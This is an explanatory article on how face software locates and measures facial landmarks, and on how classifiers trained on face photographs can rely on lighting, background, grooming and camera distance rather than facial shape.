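# How landmark-based face measurement works, and why classifiers trained on face images can pick up non-facial signals

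## What landmarks, references and non-facial signals are

Face software turns a photograph of a face into numbers. Face recognition uses the numbers to help decide whether two photographs show the same person. Facial analysis uses them to estimate age or sex in commercial products and, in a number of disputed research papers, sexual orientation, political views or criminality. Much of this software relies on landmarks, which are defined points on a face, such as the corner of an eye. A program estimates each landmark's coordinates in the image.

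Facial recognition dates from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at Panoramic Research had people mark landmarks by hand, and a computer then compared 20 normalised distances derived from them, such as the width of the mouth. Takeo Kanade's 1973 doctoral thesis proposed a way to find the landmarks automatically. Over the past decade, developers have largely replaced hand-picked measurements with numbers that a neural network learns to compute from the face image.

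### One photograph, two systems

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man on a building site. He has a short beard and a suntan, he is smiling, his cap casts a shadow across his eyes, and there is scaffolding behind him. His employer runs the photograph through a recognition system to identify him, and a researcher runs it through a classifier meant to separate extraverts from introverts.

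The recognition system works in five stages:

1. Detection: the software finds the part of the image that contains a face.
2. Landmarks: it estimates the coordinates of the eye corners, the tip of the nose, the corners of the mouth and so on.
3. Alignment: it moves, rotates and scales the image so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. Most systems use the two eyes for this.
4. Embedding: a neural network converts the aligned image into a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it so that images of one person lie close together.
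5. Comparison: the software compares this list with a stored one and returns a similarity score. Above a chosen score, the match threshold, the system declares that both images show the same person.

The researcher's classifier can share the first three stages. It then needs numbers that describe the face, either measurements between landmarks or an embedding. In the last stage, classification, a formula turns those numbers into a score for "extravert". Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built a similar system to classify sexual orientation. According to their abstract, which Bownds (2018) reprinted in *computerized gaydar threat to privacy*, deep neural networks extracted features from 35,326 facial images, and logistic regression classified them. Logistic regression is a formula that weights the features and combines them into a probability.

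*Facial Landmark Detection* (Wu and Ji, 2018) defines the output of the landmark stage as a list of image coordinates, two for each landmark. Some landmarks have a fixed anatomical meaning, such as an eye corner. Others fill in a line between those points, for instance along the edge of the face, and their exact position is partly a matter of convention.

Alignment corrects the position, size and sideways tilt of the man's head, but it doesn't change the smile, the tan or the shadow. Some of the scaffolding also remains, because developers usually crop to a square, and the corners of a square around a head show the background.

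### Verification, identification and analysis

Recognition covers two tasks, verification and identification. In verification, the man claims to be a particular employee, and the system compares him only with that employee's record. In identification, the system searches a whole database for records that resemble him, without any claim about who he is. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives unlocking a phone as a typical use of verification and criminal investigation as a typical use of identification.

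A search has more chances of error than a single comparison. If one pair of strangers in 100,000 passes the threshold, a search through 50,000 strangers' records has about a 39% chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent.

Facial analysis predicts a trait and need not identify anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to test face recognition and facial analysis software in one programme. In 2023 it split the programme into a recognition track and an analysis track to "bring clarity to our testing scope", according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. The National Academies likewise left classification by race, gender or age out of their study, reasoning that people do not normally consider it face recognition.

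Lawmakers have not settled on that usage. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill in the current Congress that would count software for inferring emotion as facial recognition, and another that would limit the term to identifying people and verifying who they are. Readers therefore have to check which task a reported accuracy for "facial recognition" refers to, because accuracy in matching two photographs of the same person is not evidence that a face reveals personality.

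### Three meanings of "reference"

Both systems judge the new photograph against something that their builders collected beforehand, and people call several different things a reference.

The recognition system uses a biometric reference, which is the stored image or embedding of a known person. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard vocabulary for biometrics, gives the face image stored on a passport as an example. If the reference is a bad photograph, the system may fail to recognise that one person.

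A reference norm is the average and spread of a measurement in a population. Suppose nose width in some population averages 35 millimetres with a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures). A nose 41 millimetres wide is then two standard deviations above the mean. This result does not identify the person, and it depends on who was in the population and whether they were measured with callipers or from photographs.

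The classifier is trained on labelled examples, which are photographs of people whom somebody has already sorted into extraverts and introverts. After training, the software usually doesn't need the examples again, because what it learned from them is stored in the weights of the formula. ISO/IEC calls the labels "ground truth", but defines the term only as annotations that users of the dataset take to be correct. An error in how the researcher chose or photographed the examples can affect every later prediction.

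A single product can combine these. Kayee Hanaoka of NIST describes an example from a test of age estimation in slides from 2025 (Hanaoka, *FATE*). Normally, the software estimates a person's age from one photograph. In a variant, it also receives an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age, so a record of one individual helps to predict a trait. The average error fell from 3.02 years to 1.99 for an algorithm from the company Idemia, but only from 3.00 to 2.61 for one from Yoti.

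### What a photograph of a face contains

The man's picture holds information of four kinds.

| Kind | What it covers | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Facial morphology | The shape of the face and its parts | Length of the nose, distance between the eyes |
| Presentation cue | Something the person chooses or does | Beard, smile, cap, tilt of the head |
| Acquisition cue | Something the making of the image adds | Sunlight, lens, camera distance, sensor noise, compression |
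| Background | What surrounds the person | Scaffolding |

Here, "non-facial signal" means everything in the table except morphology. This definition is broad, since it includes smiles, which are on the face, but it separates the shape of a face from what the person does with it.

ISO/IEC's standard vocabulary makes similar distinctions for a different purpose. In it, fidelity is how well a biometric sample represents its source, which depends on the environment, the subject's behaviour and the technology. "Character" refers to attributes that nobody can control while taking the picture, such as scars or a droopy eyelid. Passport rules apply the same distinction in practice by requiring applicants to take off their glasses, face the camera and not smile, which removes several presentation cues.

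The same difference in an image can belong in different rows depending on its cause. Wang and Kosinski suggested a hormonal reason for differences in the brightness of facial images, citing research that testosterone stimulates the cells that darken skin. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed a simpler explanation, suntan. In their survey, men attracted to the opposite sex reported a tanned face slightly more often than men attracted to the same sex, and they were 29% more likely to work outdoors (39% among those under 31). If they are right, the tan is a presentation cue. The survey makes this explanation plausible, but it did not measure how much of the brightness in any set of photographs came from the sun. A shorter camera exposure would also darken the face, and the darkness would then be an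 acquisition cue. Inherited skin colour fits none of the four rows well, because it belongs to the face but is not shape and nobody chooses it.

A beard is a grooming choice, but because it covers the jaw, it can appear in the data as a difference in bone. Wu and Ji list occlusion, the hiding of part of the face, among the main difficulties for landmark software. A program that has to place jaw points on hair may put them in different places than it would if the man were clean-shaven.

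A smile has a similar effect, since it moves the corners of the mouth and so changes the measured mouth width. If the man smiles in some pictures and not in others, averaging them reduces the effect. If he smiles in every picture, averaging doesn't reduce it. In their abstract, Wang and Kosinski divide features into fixed ones, such as nose shape, and transient ones, such as grooming style. A habitual smile is transient, but it can appear in photographs as consistently as a fixed feature.

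The shadow requires both a cap (presentation) and light from above (acquisition). When a signal has mixed causes like this, working out which change would remove it is more useful than arguing over what to call it. One could photograph the man in his cap under a cloudy sky, and again bareheaded in full sun.

### Confounders and shortcuts

For recognition, most of these signals are a nuisance, the National Academies' word for variation in lighting, expression, head position and camera noise. Developers train recognition networks on many varied photographs of each person, so a network that relied on lighting would keep mistaking one person for several. A trait classifier trained on one photograph per person has no such check. If lighting differs between the two groups, using it improves the classifier's score.

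A confounder is a property that differs between the labelled groups in a collection and could by itself explain a classifier's success. It can be facial as well as non-facial. If the extraverts in the collection are ten years younger than the introverts, age is a confounder, and it shows in the shape of the face as well as in the haircut. A shortcut is a cue that the model has learned to use because it predicts the label in that collection, although the builders meant the model to use a different cue.

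*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, a confounder, using shortcuts such as a metal token on the scans. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

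Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the builders wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The scaffolding is a suitable cue for sorting photographs by where they were taken, but relying on it is a problem when the claim is about faces.

### What an AUC measures

Researchers often measure a classifier's performance by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

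Suppose three extraverts receive the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three introverts receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair an extravert with an introvert. The extravert scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The share of people the classifier labels correctly is a different measure, which depends on the cut-off. If the researcher calls everyone who scores above 0.5 an extravert, the same scores give four correct labels out of six. With a cut-off of 0.35, they give five.

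The AUC also does not depend on how common the trait is. A test that flags 80% of a group's members and 20% of everyone else has an AUC of 0.80, counting ties as half. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 belong to the group, it flags 8 members and 198 others, so fewer than 4% of the people it flags are members.

### Why held-out images do not settle the matter

To check that a model has not merely memorised its examples, researchers shuffle the collection, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest. A good score on these held-out images shows that the model's rule works on new photographs from the same collection, but it doesn't show what the rule is.

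Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. It did very well on held-out pictures with the same layout, where any of the three rules would have worked. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned the location shortcut rather than shape or pixel count.

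The same thing can happen with the extraverts. Suppose the researcher collected 1,000 of them from a music festival's website and 1,000 introverts from library staff pages, trained on 1,600 pictures and held out 400. The held-out extraverts were also photographed under coloured stage light. A rule based on the light would do about as well on the 400 as on the 1,600, and a larger collection from the same websites would not expose it.

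Two kinds of test can help show whether a classifier relies on a non-facial signal. One uses pictures in which the suspected cue no longer goes with the label, such as extraverts and introverts photographed in the same room. If the score collapses, the classifier depended on something specific to the first collection, but the test doesn't identify what, because the light, the age difference and the smiles may all have changed together. The other test gives a classifier only the suspected cue, for example the pictures with the faces blanked out. A high score shows that the background is enough to predict the label, but not that the original classifier used it, since the faces may have carried a signal as well.

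## How software locates 68 points on a face

Landmark software learns from photographs on which people have already marked the points by hand. Given a new photograph, it estimates where those people would have put them. Two common designs are a cascade of regression trees, which many programmers use through the free software library dlib, and a neural network that produces a separate map of likely positions for each landmark.

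### What the points mark, and who placed them

The best-known scheme has 68 points. Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues (2026), in *NeoLoc-68*, trace it to MultiPIE, a collection of laboratory portraits. The organisers of a 2013 competition adopted it for 300W ("300 Faces in-the-Wild"), which is still a standard test. WFLW ("Wider Facial Landmarks in the Wild"), another standard test, uses 98 points.

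| Region | 68-point scheme | 98-point scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Jawline | 17 | 33 |
| Eyebrows | 10 | 18 |
| Eyes | 12 | 18, including the pupils |
| Nose and mouth | 29 | 29 |

The 98-point scheme mostly places more points along the same outlines. It adds a point between each pair of neighbouring jaw points, points along the lower edge of each eyebrow, two more eyelid points per eye, and a point on each pupil. Neither scheme has points on the forehead, ears or hairline.

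People place the points by hand, which is slow. One researcher on the NeoLoc-68 project placed all 76,364 points on 1,123 video frames. Wan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) attribute the small size of landmark collections to the cost of this work in *FGTBT*. The usual 300W training set has only 3,148 images.

Yang and Yeh (2025), in *Heatmap Regression without Soft-Argmax for Facial Landmark Detection*, note that annotators' marks vary along the edges of the face, where the position of a point is partly a matter of convention. A program trained on such marks learns the annotators' habits. If they always put the jaw points on the outside of a beard, the program will tend to do so too, and its points will count as correct when tested against marks by the same people.

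### Normalised mean error

Researchers score landmark software by its normalised mean error (NME):

NME = (1/N) × Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖ / d

Here N is the number of landmarks, p̂ᵢ is the estimated position of landmark i, pᵢ is its hand-marked position, and ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖ is the distance between them in pixels. Dividing by d, a measure of the face's size in the image, makes errors comparable between large and small pictures. If d is the distance between the eyes, an average error of 3 pixels on a face whose eyes are 100 pixels apart gives an NME of 3%.

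Suppose the outer corners of a man's eyes are 90 millimetres apart, a plausible round figure for an adult, and 100 pixels apart in the photo. An error of 3 pixels is then 2.7 millimetres on his face.

The NME depends on the choice of d. *FAHCD-Net* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices, the distance between the outer eye corners and that between the pupils. If the same man's pupils are 63 millimetres apart, they are 70 pixels apart in the picture, and dividing by that distance gives the same landmarks an NME of 4.3% instead of 3%. Two papers' scores are therefore comparable only if both use the same distance.

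Many papers also report a failure rate, the share of images whose NME exceeds a limit such as 8% or 10%. Some report an "AUC", which here means the area under the cumulative error curve, not the classifier AUC that measures how well scores rank members of two groups.

### A cascade of regression trees

The method in dlib dates from 2014. Kazemi and Sullivan, in *One Millisecond Face Alignment with an Ensemble of Regression Trees*, set out to solve a circular problem. To find an eye corner, a program needs to examine the right pixels, but it can't tell which pixels are the right ones until it knows roughly where the eye is. Their program starts with a guess and improves it in rounds:

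S(t+1) = S(t) + r(image, S(t))

S(t) is the shape after t rounds, where a shape is the coordinates of all the landmarks (136 numbers for 68 points). The function r, which is different in each round, calculates a correction from the image and the current shape. The first guess, S(0), is the average shape of the training faces, centred and scaled to fit the box that a face detector draws around the face.

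Each r consists of 500 small decision trees. At every branch of a tree, the program compares the brightness of two pixels:

Is I(u) − I(v) greater than τ?

I(u) and I(v) are the brightness values at positions u and v, and τ is a threshold fixed in training. The program stores each position as an offset from the nearest landmark on the average face, such as "six pixels to the right of the outer eye corner", then rotates and scales that offset to match the face in the picture. When the estimate of a landmark moves, the positions measured from it move too.

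After five such comparisons, the program reaches one of the tree's 32 end points, or leaves. Each leaf holds a correction for every landmark, so a comparison near the mouth can also move the landmark at the corner of the eye.

This example uses invented numbers for the man on the building site. The outer corner of his left eye is at (152, 118), measured in pixels from the left and top of the image. In the average face, that corner is at (140, 120), about 12 pixels too far towards his nose.

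1. In the first round, one tree compares the pixel six to the right of the estimated corner with the pixel six to the left. The estimate lies inside the eye, so the right-hand pixel falls on the white of the eye (brightness 170 on a scale from 0 to 255) and the left-hand one on the iris (60). The difference is 110, above the threshold of 40. Around a correctly placed corner, the two pixels would have been skin (150) and white (170), a difference of −20. Training faces with a large difference here mostly had their corner estimate too far inside the eye, so the leaf holds a correction of, say, 5 pixels to the right. The program adds a tenth of it. All 500 trees together move the corner to (147, 119).
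2. In the second round, the program measures its pixel positions from (147, 119). A pair with the same offsets now falls on skin just outside the eye and on the edge of the iris. The new trees move the corner to (149.5, 118.5).
3. The third round moves it to (150, 118.5). Later rounds hardly change it, and it ends up about two pixels from the hand-marked corner.

The corrections in the leaves come from training. Kazemi and Sullivan paired each training photograph with 20 starting shapes taken from other people's faces. The correction needed for each pair was the difference between the hand-marked shape and the starting shape. They fitted the first tree to these differences and each later tree to the error that remained. Each leaf holds the average remaining error of the training examples that reached it.

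Adding only a tenth of each correction prevents the trees from fitting the training faces too closely. In tests, adding the full corrections raised the error on new faces from 4.9% to 10.3%.

Kazemi and Sullivan used ten rounds, for a total of 5,000 trees and 25,000 brightness comparisons per face, which took one processor about a millisecond. They trained on 2,000 images from HELEN, a collection of photographs with 194 landmarks each, and tested on the other 330. The error was 4.9% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 9.1% and 11.1% for two older programs. On a second collection, LFPW, the error was 3.8%, but they could download only part of the collection, so they did not compare this result with earlier ones. The 68-point version that most users know comes from the dlib software library.

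Two of their other experiments show that the accuracy depends on moving the pixel positions between rounds and on the number of training images. The error rose to 7.4% when all 5,000 trees were in a single round, so that the positions never moved, and to 9.0% with 100 training images instead of 2,000.

### Heatmap networks

Most recent systems use neural networks instead. A heatmap network takes a cropped picture of the face, 256 by 256 pixels in Yang and Yeh's experiments, and produces one map for each landmark. Each position in a map has a score for how likely the landmark is to be there. The softmax function can turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

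Software usually gets a coordinate from the map in one of two ways. Argmax takes the position with the highest score. Soft-argmax averages all positions, weighted by their probabilities. If a landmark has a probability of 0.8 at column 150 and 0.2 at column 155, argmax gives 150 and soft-argmax gives 151.

In the original form of this method, developers train the network to reproduce a target map with a smooth bump around the hand-marked point. They would prefer to train it directly on the error in the coordinate, but argmax prevents this. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the highest-scoring position unchanged, so training has no signal for which way to adjust the network. Many developers adopted soft-argmax because its output changes smoothly with the scores.

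Yang and Yeh point out a flaw in this method, which is that the training error can be zero even when the network gives the correct position no probability. Suppose a map has five positions, numbered 0 to 4, and the correct one is 2. If the network gives positions 0 and 4 a probability of one half each, the average is 2 and the error is zero, but argmax would return 0 or 4. On the bearded man, the two peaks might be at the edge of the beard and the jaw beneath it, and the average would lie on neither.

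Their alternative needs no average. For a landmark with hand-marked position p, the quantity to minimise is approximately

max over all q of [Δ(p, q) + F(q)] − F(p)

F(q) is the score at position q, and Δ(p, q) is a margin that grows with the distance between p and q. The expression reaches zero only when the score at the marked position exceeds the score at every other position by at least the margin. Training therefore raises the score at the correct position and lowers competing high scores elsewhere. The researchers also blurred each hand-marked point along the nearby facial edge to imitate variation among annotators.

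The new method was only slightly more accurate. Its error on WFLW was 3.99%, against 4.02% for STAR, an earlier method with the same kind of network and soft-argmax. Without the blurring, the new method also had an error of 4.02%. The gain in training speed was larger. The new method reached an error of 4.5% after 20 passes through the training images, while STAR needed 44. Soft-argmax seems to slow training more than it harms final accuracy.

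### Results on 300W and WFLW

The 300W test set has 689 images, which researchers divide into 554 common ones and 135 challenging ones with more extreme poses, expressions and lighting. WFLW has 2,500 test images, with labelled subsets for particular difficulties. The table gives NME in per cent for four recent systems, including the one in *FreqFLD* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In each case, the error is divided by the distance between the eyes.

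| Test images | Yang and Yeh (2025) | Wan and colleagues, FGTBT (2026) | Wan and colleagues, FAHCD-Net (2026) | Ren and colleagues, FreqFLD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300W, all | 2.87 | 3.06 | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| 300W, common | 2.53 | 2.71 | 2.51 | 2.72 |
| 300W, challenging | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.52 |
| WFLW, all | 3.99 | 4.42 | 4.02 | 4.50 |
| WFLW, large pose | 6.58 | 7.43 | 7.09 | 7.54 |
| WFLW, expression | 4.26 | 4.54 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
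| WFLW, lighting | 3.90 | 4.47 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| WFLW, make-up | 3.89 | 4.37 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| WFLW, occlusion | 4.74 | 5.48 | 5.18 | 5.53 |
| WFLW, blur | 4.57 | 5.02 | 4.70 | 5.15 |

The system in *RCFormer* (2026) has lower errors than all four on both full test sets, with 3.73% on WFLW and 2.81% on 300W (2.40% on the common images and 4.32% on the challenging ones).

Small differences between the systems' scores mean little. The table lists 2.99% for FAHCD-Net, but weighting the two 300W subsets by their number of images gives 2.90%. Scores also depend on how a test crops the face, so *RCFormer* directly compares WFLW scores only between systems that used the same face boxes. FGTBT and FreqFLD had a harder task than the others because each is a single model trained on four collections with different marking schemes, which its developers merged into a list of 124 points.

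Error has fallen since the early cascades by much more than these differences. Ren and colleagues list an error of 11.13% on WFLW for ESR, a cascade method that Kazemi and Sullivan rebuilt to compare with their own. ESR's error was 25.88% on faces turned far from the camera.

A turned head is still the hardest condition. On a face with outer eye corners 90 millimetres apart, Yang and Yeh's 6.58% error for turned heads is about 6 millimetres, compared with 3.6 millimetres for WFLW as a whole. Hidden and blurred faces also raise the error. The lighting and make-up subsets are about as easy as the average image, and slightly easier for Yang and Yeh's system. Lighting may still affect landmarks, because the subsets contain different photographs of different people, and a badly lit face looking straight at the camera can easily have a lower error than a well-lit face in profile.

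### Newborns in hospital

All these systems were trained and tested on pictures from the same collections. Bin-Obaid and colleagues tried several widely used detectors on a very different group, newborn babies in hospital. They wanted to use landmarks to assess pain automatically, since many clinical pain scales rely on facial expression.

Their pictures came from hand-held videos of 113 babies in Oxford and Exeter. Staff had filmed each baby twice, once during a heel prick for a blood sample and once during a painless procedure. The researchers took ten frames per baby, nine from the heel prick, and dropped the few in which something hid the face completely. They used 557 frames to adapt their own detector, NeoLoc-68, and kept 566 frames of other babies for testing.

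A face counted as missed if the software found no face, or if the box it drew overlapped too little with the correct one. NME covers only the remaining faces, with the error divided by the distance between the eye centres. The last column of the table combines the miss and failure rates into the share of all 566 faces that the software found and measured with an error within 8%.

| Detector | NME on public collections | NME on newborns | Newborn faces missed | Newborn faces within 8% |
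|---|---|---|---|---|
| dlib | 7.29% | 81.16% | 87.46% | 3% |
| FAN | 9.73% | 14.91% | 25.27% | 11% |
| PIPNet | 6.98% | 8.26% | 18.02% | 49% |
| SPIGA | 5.88% | 13.74% | face location supplied | 48% |
| HRNet | 7.66% | 15.60% | face location supplied | 30% |
| NeoLoc-68 before adaptation | 5.37% | 9.34% | 5.30% | 42% |
| NeoLoc-68 after adaptation | – | 6.36% | 1.77% | 76% |

dlib missed 495 of the 566 faces. On the 71 that it found, the average error was four-fifths of the distance between the eyes, so in some of these pictures the landmarks must have been nowhere near the correct places. On the public collections, which consist mostly of adults, it missed 10% of faces.

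NME excludes missed faces, so a detector can improve its score by missing the most difficult ones. Before adaptation, NeoLoc-68 had a higher NME than PIPNet but missed far fewer faces, so neither figure alone shows which was more useful. PIPNet was slightly ahead on the measure in the last column.

Adapting NeoLoc-68 on the 557 hospital frames then raised its score from 42% to 76%. Part of that gain may be specific to this project, because the adaptation and test frames came from the same hospitals and the same person marked both.

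The study doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the babies' faces. Newborns have different facial proportions from adults, but the hospital pictures also contained medical equipment, unusual head positions, poor lighting and blur from sudden movements. Running the same detectors on babies photographed at home could separate these causes. Bin-Obaid and colleagues mention a collection that comes close, InfAnFace, which has 410 pictures of infants from the internet, each marked with 68 landmarks. If a detector did well on those pictures and badly on the hospital ones, the equipment and the filming conditions would be the more likely cause.

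### How lighting and training faces can shift the points

A missed face is easy to notice. Small shifts in the same direction across many pictures are a more serious problem for a classifier that uses landmark positions. An average NME doesn't reveal these shifts because it measures how far each point is off, not in which direction.

Suppose a detector's estimate of a mouth corner varies randomly between pictures, with a standard deviation of 4% of the distance between the eyes. Averaging over 1,000 photographs reduces this random error to about 0.13%. Suppose also that bright sun makes the detector put the point 1% too far out. Averaging doesn't reduce this error, because it is the same in every sunny picture. If a researcher photographed one group in the sun and the other indoors, the first group would appear to have slightly wider mouths even if the faces were identical.

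Lighting can cause such a shift in a regression-tree cascade because the trees compare the brightness of pixels. Kazemi and Sullivan chose differences between pixels because these are relatively insensitive to overall lighting. If every pixel becomes 40 units darker, the difference between the white of the man's eye and his iris is still 110. But a shadow usually reduces brightness in proportion. If his cap cuts the light to a third, the two values fall from 170 and 60 to about 57 and 20. The difference is now 37, just below the threshold of 40, so the program takes the other branch of the tree. The edge of a shadow causes more trouble because it can darken one pixel of a pair and leave the other bright, even when both are on skin of the same colour.

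Neural networks don't use fixed comparisons of this kind, but they too depend on the lighting in their training pictures. Developers therefore alter those pictures at random. Yang and Yeh changed the brightness, added blur and covered parts of the image. When Bin-Obaid and colleagues adapted their detector to the hospital, they also reset the range of random colour and brightness changes to match the hospital pictures. These changes make a network less sensitive to lighting, but only for the kinds of change the developers included.

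The faces in the training set matter most when the picture is unclear. Suppose that, in deep shadow, the visible pixels fit two positions for an eye corner, column 150 and column 154. Among training faces that looked like this, 90% had the corner at 150 and 10% at 154. A program trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average, 150.4, which is off by 0.4 pixels for someone from the majority and 3.6 pixels for someone from the minority. A network that picks the most probable position would output 150, which is right for the majority and off by 4 pixels for the minority. In a clear picture, the pixels would fit only one position, and the landmark would be accurate for both people.

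The software therefore places landmarks too close to their positions on a typical face when a person's face is unusual in the training set, and bad light makes this error worse. The error could hide a real difference between two groups, or create a false one if both groups have the same unusual faces but one was photographed in worse light.

Missed faces can also distort a comparison when a researcher runs dlib over a large collection and keeps only the pictures in which it finds a face. In Bin-Obaid and colleagues' tests, dlib found every face in one set of laboratory portraits but missed almost 20% of those in WFLW. If one group's photographs are more often dark, blurred or taken from the side, more of its members drop out, and those who remain may not be typical of the group.

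A researcher measuring the effect of lighting alone needs pictures of the same person in the same pose under different lights. MultiPIE, the source of the 68-point scheme, systematically varies pose, lighting and expression across more than 300 people. If two of its pictures differ only in lighting, any consistent shift in the landmarks would come from the detector, because the face is the same.

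## How landmark positions become measurements, and what the camera does to them

Landmark coordinates are in pixels, so they depend on the face's size and location in the picture. Before comparing faces, researchers convert the coordinates into measurements that stay the same when someone enlarges, moves or rotates the picture. This conversion does not remove the effects of camera distance, head pose or expression, which change the proportions of the face in the image.

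### Ratios and angles

The simplest conversion is to divide every distance by the distance between the pupils:

r = ‖a − b‖ / ‖p₁ − p₂‖

Here a and b are two landmarks, such as the left and right edges of the nose, and p₁ and p₂ are the pupils. Suppose the man on the building site has a nose 40 pixels wide and pupils 70 pixels apart. His nose ratio is 40/70, or 0.57. In a copy twice the size, the distances are 80 and 140 pixels and the ratio is still 0.57.

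An error in locating the pupils affects every ratio. If the software places them 72 pixels apart instead of 70, all the man's ratios fall by about 3%. Short distances are also unreliable. A one-pixel error changes a lip thickness of 8 pixels by 12.5%, but a cheekbone width of 150 pixels by less than 1%.

Angles need no unit of length. For the angle at the middle of the mouth between the lines to the two outer eye corners, the formula is

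cos α = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u and v are the arrows from the mouth to each corner. If the corners are 90 millimetres apart and the mouth is 65 millimetres below the line between them, the angle is about 69 degrees in a picture of any size.

### Procrustes alignment

Dividing by the pupil distance gives two landmarks a special role. Procrustes alignment, named after a figure in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed, uses all the landmarks equally. It finds the shift t, rotation R and scale s that bring the landmarks p₁, p₂ and so on as close as possible to the corresponding points q₁, q₂ and so on of a reference shape:

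minimise Σ ‖s R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

For a flat picture, the solution takes three steps:

1. Subtract the average position from each set of points, so that both shapes are centred on zero. Call the centred landmarks (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the centred reference points (uᵢ, vᵢ).
2. Rotate the landmarks by the angle θ for which tan θ = Σ(xᵢvᵢ − yᵢuᵢ) / Σ(xᵢuᵢ + yᵢvᵢ), choosing the direction that brings the shapes together.
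3. Multiply the rotated landmarks by s, which is Σ(x′ᵢuᵢ + y′ᵢvᵢ) / Σ(x′ᵢ² + y′ᵢ²), where (x′ᵢ, y′ᵢ) are their rotated positions.

The reference is often the average of all the faces in the study. The faces must be aligned before they can be averaged properly, so researchers align them all to one face, average them, realign them to that average, and repeat until the average stops changing. They then analyse how far each landmark still is from its reference point.

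### Comparing a measurement with a norm

A z-score gives a measurement's distance from the average of a reference norm, in standard deviations:

z = (x − m) / σ

The z-score of a measurement x is (x − m)/σ, where m is the population average and σ is the standard deviation. If cheekbone width divided by pupil distance averages 2.14 in some population, with a standard deviation of 0.10 (invented figures), a person with a ratio of 2.29 has a z-score of 1.5.

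*An Exploration of Sample Representativeness in Anthropometric Facial Comparison* (2010) examined whether one norm works for everyone, using the three-dimensional positions of 30 landmarks on a large sample of faces. Men's and women's faces differed clearly in every age group, and men's faces also differed clearly by age. The study concluded that forensic databases need separate groups for men and women, and may also need to be divided by ancestry and, for men, by age. In a combined norm made up mostly of men, a woman with average proportions for a woman could appear unusual.

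### Recognising people by measured distances

The first automatic system of this kind, described in Kanade's *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (1973), used z-scores to combine measurements with different units. Kanade calculated 16 ratios and angles for each photograph and converted each measurement into a z-score, using the average and spread in his collection. To compare two photographs, he added the differences between their z-scores, in four versions that gave large differences more or less weight.

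His collection had two photographs each of 20 young people, none with glasses, a beard or a moustache. He took the second photograph a month after the first and in a different place. The program had to match each person in one set to the same person in the other. With all 16 measurements, it identified 9 or 10 of the 20, depending on the formula, while measurements made by hand gave 12 to 15 correct matches. Random guessing would identify one on average.

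Kanade then left out the three measurements that varied most between photographs of the same person. The best result was now 15 out of 20, for both the computer and the hand measurements. This probably overstates how well the method would do on new people, because he used the same 40 photographs to choose which measurements to drop, and could also use them to pick the best formula.

No single measurement was much use for recognizing a person. For each measurement, he ranked the other 39 photographs by how closely they matched a given photograph. The second photograph of the same person ranked about 14th on average with computer measurements and 13th with hand measurements, compared with 20th by chance.

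He also observed that lighting affected the landmarks. His program found lines by looking for sharp changes in brightness, and it tended to place the sides of the face slightly to the darker side of the true edge. He later scanned the eyes, nose and mouth again in finer detail, but not the sides of the face.

In *Face Recognition through Geometrical Features*, published two decades later, Roberto Brunelli and Tomaso Poggio tested the approach on a larger group, using 188 photographs of 47 people. Their program rotated and scaled each face so that the eyes were level and 55 pixels apart, then took 22 measurements, including nose width, the position of the mouth and 11 distances describing the shape of the chin. The variance between photographs of one person was a third to a half of the variance between different people. A measurement from one photograph was therefore a rough guide to the person,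 and the program did better when it averaged several photographs of each person to make the stored reference.

*Face recognition* (Brunelli and Poggio, 1993) compared measurements with templates. A template is a stored piece of a photograph, and the program compares its pattern of light and dark directly with the new picture. Recognition was about 90% correct with measurements and 100% correct with templates. A template retains details that a list of distances leaves out, such as the texture of the eyebrows and the shape of the eyelids. It can also retain shadows, so although the extra detail helped in this test, some of it may not have come from the face.

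### Camera distance

In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a camera, an object of width W at distance Z from the pinhole has an image of width

w = f × W / Z

where f is the distance from the pinhole to the film or sensor. Nearer parts of a face therefore appear larger than parts further back. Dividing by the pupil distance doesn't correct this, because the nose is in front of the pupils and the cheekbones are behind them.

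For an illustration, suppose the man's pupils are 63 millimetres apart. His nose is 36 millimetres wide and lies 20 millimetres in front of his eyes. His cheekbones are 135 millimetres wide and lie 60 millimetres behind his eyes. If the camera is D millimetres from his eyes, the measured ratios are

cheekbones / pupils = (135 / 63) × D / (D + 60)

nose / pupils = (36 / 63) × D / (D − 20)

| Camera to eyes | Cheekbones / pupils | Nose / pupils |
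|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 1.79 | 0.61 |
| 600 mm | 1.95 | 0.59 |
| 1,500 mm | 2.06 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 mm | 2.10 | 0.58 |
| True ratio | 2.14 | 0.57 |

At 300 millimetres, the distance of a close selfie, his cheekbones measure 17% too narrow and his nose 7% too wide. These figures assume that each part of the face is a flat strip at a single depth, so those for a real face would differ somewhat.

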